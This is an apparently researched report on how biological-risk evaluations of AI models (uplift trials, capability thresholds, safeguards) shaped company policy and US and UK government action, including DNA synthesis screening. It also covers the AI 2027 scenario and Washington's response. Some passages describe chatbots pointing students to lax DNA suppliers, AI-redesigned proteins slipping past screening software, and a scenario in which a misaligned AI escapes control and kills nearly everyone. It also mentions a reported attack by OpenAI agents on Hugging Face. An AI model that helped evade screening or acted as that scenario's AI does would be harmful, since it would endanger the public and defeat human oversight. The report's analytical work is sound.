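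OpenAI's stated reason was gradual progress. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of the High rating, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. OpenAI argued that improvements that might look minor individually could together take a model over the threshold. The argument is sound if small improvements do accumulate, but it doesn't identify which one crosses the threshold, so OpenAI could have made the same argument one model earlier or later.

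The test results were mixed here too. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, though all of the models beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model but below the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that SecureBio chose because they depend on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

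OpenAI also asked seven experts to use a version without safeguards for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but expected inexperienced users to be held back by their lack of practical skill and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could have set even semi-experienced people back by months. Because the High threshold is about novices, these opinions supported the rating less than the experts' overall enthusiasm suggests.

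Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive safeguards (Fortune, 2025). These safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using systems that flag suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI soon gave the same precautionary rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release.

Google DeepMind reached a similar position in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Its tests include an "alert threshold", an early warning that a model may be approaching what the company calls a critical capability level. Here, that level means being able to significantly help people with few resources who want to cause mass casualties. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some areas to reach the alert threshold, but that the company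 needed more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level.

Google DeepMind added safeguards in the meantime, including monitoring and the ability to disable abusive accounts. Its security already met the standard this level would require, so the alert changed how it deployed the model more than how it protected the model's weights.

The company's evidence came from multiple-choice questions, experts' assessments of longer answers and red-teaming. It noted that the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. In June 2025 Ho and Berg estimated that automatically marked question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological-risk tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. They found no published biological-risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and a rule that depends on test results can't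 constrain a company that doesn't run the test.

All three companies added safeguards before determining whether their models crossed the threshold. They therefore did not need an uplift trial to make the decision, although Anthropic's trial gave outsiders more to examine. The companies may also have influenced one another. By July, OpenAI would have looked less careful than a competitor if it had released a similarly capable system with only ordinary safeguards.

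### Harder tests for newer models

As models improved, companies began testing them against the next threshold. A later Anthropic system card lists a virology uplift trial and red-teaming for ASL-4. When the company released Opus 4, it associated ASL-4 with substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, such as help designing new weapons. Ruling out ASL-4 capabilities is therefore a different finding from ruling out the capabilities covered by the threshold about novices.

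The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported another virology trial. According to an online summary of the card, *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 in the group that used Mythos Preview as an agent. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Dividing 0.68 by 0.27 gives an uplift of about 2.5, almost the same as Opus 4's in 2025. The earlier participants planned how to acquire a weapon and the later ones worked on virology, so the similar ratios don't show whether the newer model was more dangerous. The fall in critical failures is better evidence of improvement, because it compares two models tested in the same kind of trial.

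The thresholds have changed as well as the tests. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added a category called tracked capability levels in some areas of risk. Such changes may make the rules more precise, but they also make it harder to tell whether a company has become more or less cautious.

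### What happened in a real laboratory

All these trials measured written plans. Anthropic had run a trial closer to the real task in 2024, when it gave eight people basic laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, though all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company inferred that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. It acknowledged that the tasks were easy and that there were too few participants to settle the question, and it helped sponsor a larger trial.

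That trial ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous answers. The models included Claude Opus 4, which had triggered ASL-3 weeks earlier.

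Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They got safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no technical help from staff. Assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

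Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the group without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that the models hurt. With two more successes, the language-model group would have been ahead at 7.8%. The confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

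Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. Still, it makes a very large average effect from those models look unlikely.

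Some of the partial results favoured the models more clearly. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers in a task that required analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does.

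In a survey accompanying the trial, biology experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with language models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks, a ratio of 2.25. Both percentages were too high. The researchers had been even more optimistic when they planned the trial, so they made it too small. At the observed success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

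These results are hard to compare with Anthropic's 2.53, which is a ratio of marks for a written plan, because Hong and colleagues measured how many people could do laboratory work. An AI model can double the quality of a plan without doubling anyone's chance of carrying it out. Anthropic had said it was unsure how uplift in its tests translated into the real world and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The laboratory trial suggests that anyone using such a model should reduce the written score considerably before treating it as practical uplift.

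The trial's result doesn't show that the 2025 safeguards were unnecessary. Ho and Berg had warned beforehand that laboratory studies could overestimate or underestimate the danger. The participants had equipment that an attacker might struggle to obtain, which could make success too easy. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks and much stronger motivation, which would make the study underestimate the danger. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They used mid-2025 models, so the result is weak evidence about models released since.

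### Too lenient or too strict?

Some critics think companies loosen their rules when the rules become inconvenient. In May 2025 they complained that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before it released Opus 4. Anthropic defended its process for changing the policy, in which the chief executive and another senior officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to hold the company accountable. This process gives some protection against hasty changes but doesn't prevent deliberate ones, and Anthropic later withdrew a central commitment, its pledge to pause.

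The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* makes a related complaint about security, arguing that OpenAI's standard for a High-rated model is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the company has met it. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI for applying the rating without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests. Both assessments can be right, since OpenAI disclosed much more about what its model could do than about how well it protected the model from theft.

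Other critics consider the safeguards excessive. In remarks reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Barak acknowledged their view that biological risk from AI is not real and that models only repeat what a search would find. The trials of written plans are evidence against the second claim, because participants with both Claude and the internet did much better than those with only the internet.

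The sceptics have a stronger argument, which is that making a weapon takes manual skill learned by practice and an expensive laboratory that is hard to assemble unnoticed. Quizzes and written plans don't properly test whether someone could overcome these obstacles. The low completion rates in the Hong trial support the argument about skill, since about 94% of participants failed even with a laboratory provided.

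Ho and Berg replied that virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. They thought the companies' tests provided no strong evidence either way about whether amateurs could build biological weapons with AI, and therefore considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

The case for the safeguards depends partly on their drawbacks. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, though Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of uses. Anthropic also said they added a moderate amount of computation. A company that believes there is even a small chance of a pandemic can easily accept these drawbacks, but a biologist whose ordinary questions keep getting blocked may disagree, especially since Anthropic can't quantify the risk the classifiers reduce.

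Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. A trial could in principle show this, but it would need many more participants than the 153 in Hong and colleagues' trial, and they published their results nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model before the participants finished.

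## How did biological-risk assessments change government policy?

AI companies responded to biological risk by limiting what their models would tell people, while the American government concentrated on a later step, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which practice *synthesis screening*: they compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. In October 2023, President Biden made screening a condition of federal research funding through an executive order on AI. Researchers and Anthropic's chief executive had warned that summer that AI could help amateurs cause mass casualties. But government advisers had proposed the same funding condition in 2006, so the warnings may have prompted the government to adopt an existing idea.

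### A classroom exercise and a Senate hearing

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how someone might make them and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as somebody credibly identified a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, language models would put it within reach of people with little or no laboratory training.

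That conclusion goes well beyond the exercise. No second group attempted the task with only a search engine, so the result doesn't measure uplift. Nobody tested whether the students could have acted on the advice, either. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, called it an "open question" whether existing chatbots taught such subjects better than search engines did. The most useful finding for a policymaker was the list of lax suppliers, because a government could deal with them regardless of what chatbots turned out to be able to do.

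Dario Amodei presented a forecast to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Extrapolating from existing systems, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks (quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*).

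Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate hearing, took note of the forecast. He told the witnesses that several of them had put the timeline at two years and that it might be shorter (The Washington Times, 2023). But the White House wrote the rule that followed, and the evidence that its drafters used Amodei's forecast or the MIT exercise is mostly the timing.

### From an AI order to a DNA rule

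Besides its reporting rules for AI developers, Executive Order 14110 had a section on synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe four tasks that Biden gave to federal agencies:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen orders.
- Agencies that fund research would require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it.
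- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with industry on technical specifications.
- The Department of Homeland Security would test the screening systems and recommend improvements every year.

The second task was the important change because suppliers were free to ignore the health department's existing screening guidance, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* points out.

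OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. The announcement ties the framework to the AI order and says that it "helps manage the risks of AI so that we can seize its benefits". Concern about AI is therefore a *stated basis* for the framework. This is a much weaker link than one to a particular assessment, because an official could have written the same sentence after reading Amodei's testimony, the MIT paper or a newspaper article.

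Under the framework, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) against government lists of controlled pathogens and toxins from April 2025. From October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and also look for harmful sequences from organisms that weren't on the lists, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. When OSTP revised the framework in September 2024, it narrowed the definition of a sequence of concern at the request of scientists and companies, not because of new evidence about AI.

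These duties applied whatever a model scored on a test, so none of them was a *built-in trigger* like Anthropic's capability thresholds. They would have stayed the same if every uplift trial had found no uplift.

### What happened when the tests were reassuring

Two studies in January 2024, three months after the order and three months before the framework, found almost no effect from giving people access to AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise by RAND, which had advised the White House on the order. RAND recruited 15 teams of three people, each to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. All the teams could use the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot.

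RAND wrote in its summary that existing language models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a stronger version, that language models "do not increase the risk", and thought it might overstate a study that examined only planning. The weaker wording is better because there were so few teams for each scenario and chatbot that one unusually good or bad team could greatly affect the comparison. RAND's researchers acknowledged that the method was sensitive to such differences.

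OpenAI's larger trial recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. It compared people who had the internet with people who also had GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, though it presented the trial as a starting point and not as proof of safety.

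Neither study visibly changed federal policy. In February 2024 NIST announced that it would develop safety tools for synthetic biology with a nonprofit consortium, and gave the possible misuse of AI as a reason. OSTP published its framework on schedule in April and gave the same reason.

Officials could defend keeping the rule. Both studies tested existing chatbots, while Amodei's forecast was about the models of mid-2025 to mid-2026. Screening also works against attackers who never use AI, so it can be useful even if AI uplift is low. Still, the rule evidently did not depend on how much uplift anyone had measured, since officials introduced it shortly after an exercise with no comparison group and left it unchanged after two studies that had comparison groups.

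### Seventeen years of earlier proposals

The government's interest in screening goes back to experiments in which scientists rebuilt viruses from synthetic DNA. The table lists the main American steps.

| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommends tying federal funding to suppliers that screen | Advice |
| October 2010 | The health department publishes its first screening guidance | Voluntary |
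| August 2020 | The department asks the public how to revise the guidance | None |
| April 2022 | It publishes a draft that covers more products and sequences as short as 50 nucleotides | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | It publishes the final version; Biden signs the AI order | Voluntary guidance, then a planned funding condition |
| April 2024 | OSTP publishes its framework | Condition of federal funding from 2025 |
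| May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 90 days | Leaves the 2024 framework's standing unclear |
| November 2026 | The White House publishes the replacement | Condition of federal funding, with checks and penalties |

The 2022 draft is the best evidence that the policy's content did not come from AI assessments. The health department published it seven months before ChatGPT's release, and it already included the 50-nucleotide limit that OSTP later adopted for its second stage. Epstein and colleagues trace the revision to changes in DNA technology and to a 2018 paper in which Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

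Members of Congress introduced two bills on gene synthesis before Amodei's testimony, so the testimony can't have prompted them. Senators introduced the first on 18 July 2023, and Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey introduced the second on 21 July. Concern about AI may still have contributed to the second bill, because in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Eshoo had urged White House officials to address the biosecurity risks that AI was creating.

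Even the MIT exercise came partly from people who already favoured screening. One of its authors, Kevin Esvelt, works at the MIT Media Lab, which began developing free screening software in 2019. This suggests that the students' results gave its authors a new argument for a measure they had wanted for years, though it doesn't discredit the exercise.

The AI order did give screening legal force, by making it a condition of federal funding in October 2023. After the board's 2006 report, an interagency group had chosen voluntary guidance because it would be easier to update and wouldn't need a regulator. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply, since federal grantees buy so much of the DNA they sell. The government didn't impose one until the order, and the health department's final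 guidance, issued the same month, remained voluntary.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) counted three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. They attribute the increase partly to AI, but also to the coronavirus pandemic, American intelligence on foreign bioweapons programmes and support from the DNA industry. Only four of the 18 actions mention AI in their titles, but that count understates AI's role because it leaves out the 2024 framework.

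Assessments of AI risk probably changed when screening became a funding condition, but had little effect on what suppliers had to do. Biden was going to sign a long order on AI anyway, and biosecurity specialists had a finished proposal that would fit into it. If a plan for a funding condition turned up in White House papers from 2022, the effect on timing would look small too.

### Screening without the AI order

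In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order before NIST and the Department of Homeland Security had produced the specifications and tests it called for. This was a partial test of whether screening depended entirely on worry about AI. If it did, screening would be expected to disappear along with the order.

The Trump administration had rejected its predecessor's AI policy, but it asked for stricter screening in an order on the safety of biological research, which Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order's main subject was gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* reports that Section 4(b) told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework within 90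 days and make screening verifiable. Trump also wanted to extend screening to research without federal money.

Two months later, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration again cited AI as a reason for gene synthesis screening. The plan presented screening as a critical safeguard as AI changed the risks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Officials could justify the same measure by whichever concern was prominent at the time, as the rival explanation would predict.

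Despite this support in principle, OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline for the rule. Biosecurity then got little attention in Washington, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Some lawyers still expected the second stage of the 2024 framework to begin on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) warned suppliers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance they needed to comply.

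Britain took a milder course in October 2024, when its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published voluntary screening guidance for both suppliers and their customers. It resembles the American health department's 2023 guidance, which is also voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the spread of such policies mainly to informal contacts among officials in different countries and to the size of each market. If they are right, the American example influenced Britain more than any particular estimate of AI risk did.

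### An estimate of what screening is worth

Most of the AI assessments reported a growing danger to policymakers but did not estimate how much screening would reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published estimates of both in July 2025. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for ten years.

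| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same AI, with mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts estimated that the two protections together would remove nearly all the additional risk from AI. A government deciding whether to require screening can't tell from the combined figure how much of the reduction comes from screening. The estimates are also opinions about events with almost no precedent. The experts judged timing poorly, since most expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030 and test results suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so.

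The study was published too late to affect Trump's May 2025 order, and in the same month as the AI Action Plan. It is unknown whether officials used it in writing the 2026 screening policy, so there is no basis for grading it even as *cited*.

### The rules in late 2026

The White House published the replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. Benchtop machines that make DNA must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full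 effect in October 2027.

Worries about AI were again part of the context. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. ChinaTalk notes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, so the AI companies had something to gain from a mandate. The suppliers also had a commercial reason to support one. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and that competitors who skip it may win the order.

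In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the screening software suppliers use, in computer tests. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper came out, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. The researchers had not shown that the designs would be dangerous, and the companies, rather than a government, decided to make the fixes. Even so, this is a clearer case of an assessment changing a decision than the 2024 framework is, because the companies would have had no reason to write the fixes without the finding.

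Specialists welcomed the November policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays interviews from the journal *Science*. Esvelt, who co-authored the 2023 exercise, said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but found some of its wording vague. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that attackers have other ways to obtain pathogens, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

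The policy still doesn't bind private buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Suppliers that serve both groups may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover the whole market, and the House has a narrower one. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

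## Did expert warnings and scenarios move governments?

The British government began its best-known AI safety programme before most of the warnings that people credit for it, as happened with DNA screening in the United States. In 2023 it set up a taskforce to strengthen British AI, and within eight months it turned the taskforce into an institute that tests models for danger. The US vice president read a scenario in which AI escapes human control, but the administration kept trying to build AI faster than China.

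### Britain in 2023

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots | Decision |
| 22 March | A Future of Life Institute open letter asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Warning |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce an initial £100 million | Decision |
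| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, explains that he has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers | Warning |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Meeting |
| 30 May | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Warning |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety | Decision |
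| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair | Decision |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute as the government releases its papers on frontier-AI risks | Decision |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and Britain launches the institute | Decision |

The taskforce can't have been a response to the open letter, which came nine days later. Its funding came after the letter but before Hinton's warning and the extinction statement. When ministers announced the money, they said they wanted Britain to have its own capability in foundation models and to use them safely across the economy. They compared the taskforce to the one that had bought Britain's coronavirus vaccines.

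The warnings had more chance to influence the taskforce's work. Hogarth, an investor, had written in the *Financial Times* in April that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". Two months later, the government chose him to lead the taskforce and gave his team safety research to do before the summit. The budget stayed at £100 million, but the taskforce spent it on a different problem from the one ministers had emphasised in April.

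Sunak had also heard about extreme risks before the extinction statement. The government's account of his 24 May meeting with the three chief executives lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". All three signed the statement six days later. Sunak announced the summit only eight days after the statement, so officials had probably been considering one already.

In his speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement to explain why he was acting, which makes the experts' warning a *stated basis* for the institute. He also described loss of control as an unlikely, extreme case that people need not lose sleep over. Another of his reasons was that AI companies should not be left to assess their own systems, which would justify a government testing institute even if there were no risk of extinction.

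The government's own scenarios came late in the sequence. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science, described five versions of the world in 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls access to it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it and how well countries get along. In one, criminals and others use widely available AI to do harm, and in another, AI disappoints. Officials presented the scenarios as ways to test policies, not as predictions, so a minister could check whether a plan would work in all five. An institute that tests models would be useful in the worlds where AI advances quickly, and Britain would lose little by having one if AI disappointed.

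Officials also wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts thought it very unlikely. They published this more than four months after Sunak announced the summit, so the published version fails Collier's hoop test because it came too late to influence that decision. Drafts may have reached him before the announcement.

GPT-4's release in March 2023 is an obvious common cause of the warnings and the government response, since it alarmed researchers and interested ministers in the same weeks. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on a technology dominated by American and Chinese companies, and hosting a summit was an easy way to try. At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but accepted no binding duties.

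Without the warnings, the taskforce's purpose and the summit's subject would probably have been different, but the warnings probably had little or no effect on the first £100 million. Internal papers from April and May 2023 would show whether ministers had planned to focus on safety before they chose Hogarth.

### *Situational Awareness* and a second Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about AGI and national security. He estimated that developers were increasing training compute about threefold each year and that better algorithms had a similar effect. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He compared this with the gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He also expected the American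 government to start its own AGI project by about 2028, similar to the Manhattan Project.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its leading recommendation of the year. The proposal closely resembles *Situational Awareness*, which had by then reached people near power, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it publicly in September. But nobody has produced minutes, drafts or testimony showing that the commissioners used the essays, so *Situational Awareness* can't be graded even as *read* in this case. The commission could have reached the idea independently, since it exists to study competition with China and Americans usually cite the Manhattan Project when they want a large, urgent research programme.

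Even if the link were proven, it would show influence on advice rather than policy. The Congress that received the recommendation ended in January 2025 without creating the programme. In November 2025 President Trump likened his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's aim was to use AI to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

### How the *AI 2027* team wrote its scenario

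Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. In 2027 OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going for fear of China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The team wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In it, the Americans stop to build a system they can control, and combine their companies' computing power to stay ahead.

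Eli Lifland, one of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to write what they thought most likely on timing, misalignment and the government's involvement. On smaller details, they forced themselves to make a specific guess even when any guess was unlikely to be right. He recalled giving the AI's goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct.

This method makes a scenario vivid but almost certainly wrong as a whole. If five independent details each have a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 1 in 3,000. A policymaker would have to keep the main claims and discard most of the plot, which is hard when the scenario reads like a thriller. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a MIRI researcher found only the race ending realistic and called the slowdown ending an exercise in hope.

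Kokotajlo's reputation helped AI 2027 get attention. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author introduced him by saying that his 2021 scenario had turned out mostly right, though it had predicted American restrictions on chip exports for 2024 and they came in 2022. By the team's count, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks.

### What Vance read, and what he did

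The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario in mid-May (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Days later, he interviewed Vice President JD Vance in Rome (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Vance said he had not listened to the Kokotajlo episode but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", and that such things worried him.

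Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The vice president said he had read *AI 2027*, which is more evidence of readership than most modellers have, but he didn't connect it to any decision. The administration's next large statement on AI, the July 2025 Action Plan *Winning the Race*, contained no plan for a pause. It did call for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for tests of national-security risks, both of which fit the scenario's concerns. But safety researchers had been asking for such research and testing for years, and officials didn't credit *AI 2027* with either.

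By September 2026, the warnings had not moved President Trump. Asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he told a reporter, "No, I don't have any." He worried instead that the United States might not "win AI" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington to that summer's warnings. However, the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model, apparently because it feared a more immediate danger, hacking (Transformer, *Government control of AI has begun*).

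### Did it open a discussion or feed a race?

Readers disagree about what Vance's answer shows. Some think it was a remarkable success for one piece of writing. Competition with China had dominated American technology policy for over a decade, yet the vice president admitted that AI might escape control and didn't dismiss a pause.

Others think Vance learned the wrong lesson from the scenario. Competition with a Chinese laboratory drives most of the plot, and only the American AI ever ends up safely under human control. In the hopeful ending, the United States avoids disaster partly by keeping its lead. A reader could easily conclude that safety and beating China are the same goal, and when Vance was asked about losing control of AI, he responded with a concern about China.

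At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Trump had already ordered his officials to sustain American dominance in AI. The scenario can't have created their commitment to the race, though it may have reinforced it. There is little sign that it weakened that commitment. Vance sounded less certain in Rome in May, but that may be because he was answering a direct question about disaster rather than giving a prepared speech, as he had in Paris.

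In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but only accelerated it. He had earlier called material like *AI 2027* practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors give more money to companies that seem close to AGI.

Belief in imminent AGI may plausibly explain why investors want speed, but the White House is a poor example. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, both opposed slowing the industry. Yet Krishnan dismissed "this notion of imminent AGI" as a harmful distraction, and Sacks called the "Doomer narratives" wrong, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. If the officials who most wanted speed didn't believe AGI was close, that belief can't have been essential to their policy.

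There is some evidence that loss of control has become an ordinary subject among officials. In September 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department or still did. But officials who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. It also came out weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave officials reason to be alarmed without a scenario from 2025.

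### When the forecast moved

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI was advancing somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the country had built its national policy around a fantasy. He reported that Krishnan was angry too and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, and he complained that the podcasts he thought guided the White House had refused to let him reply.

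The table gives the two forecasters' median AGI timelines, from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (scenario published) | 2028 | 2031 |
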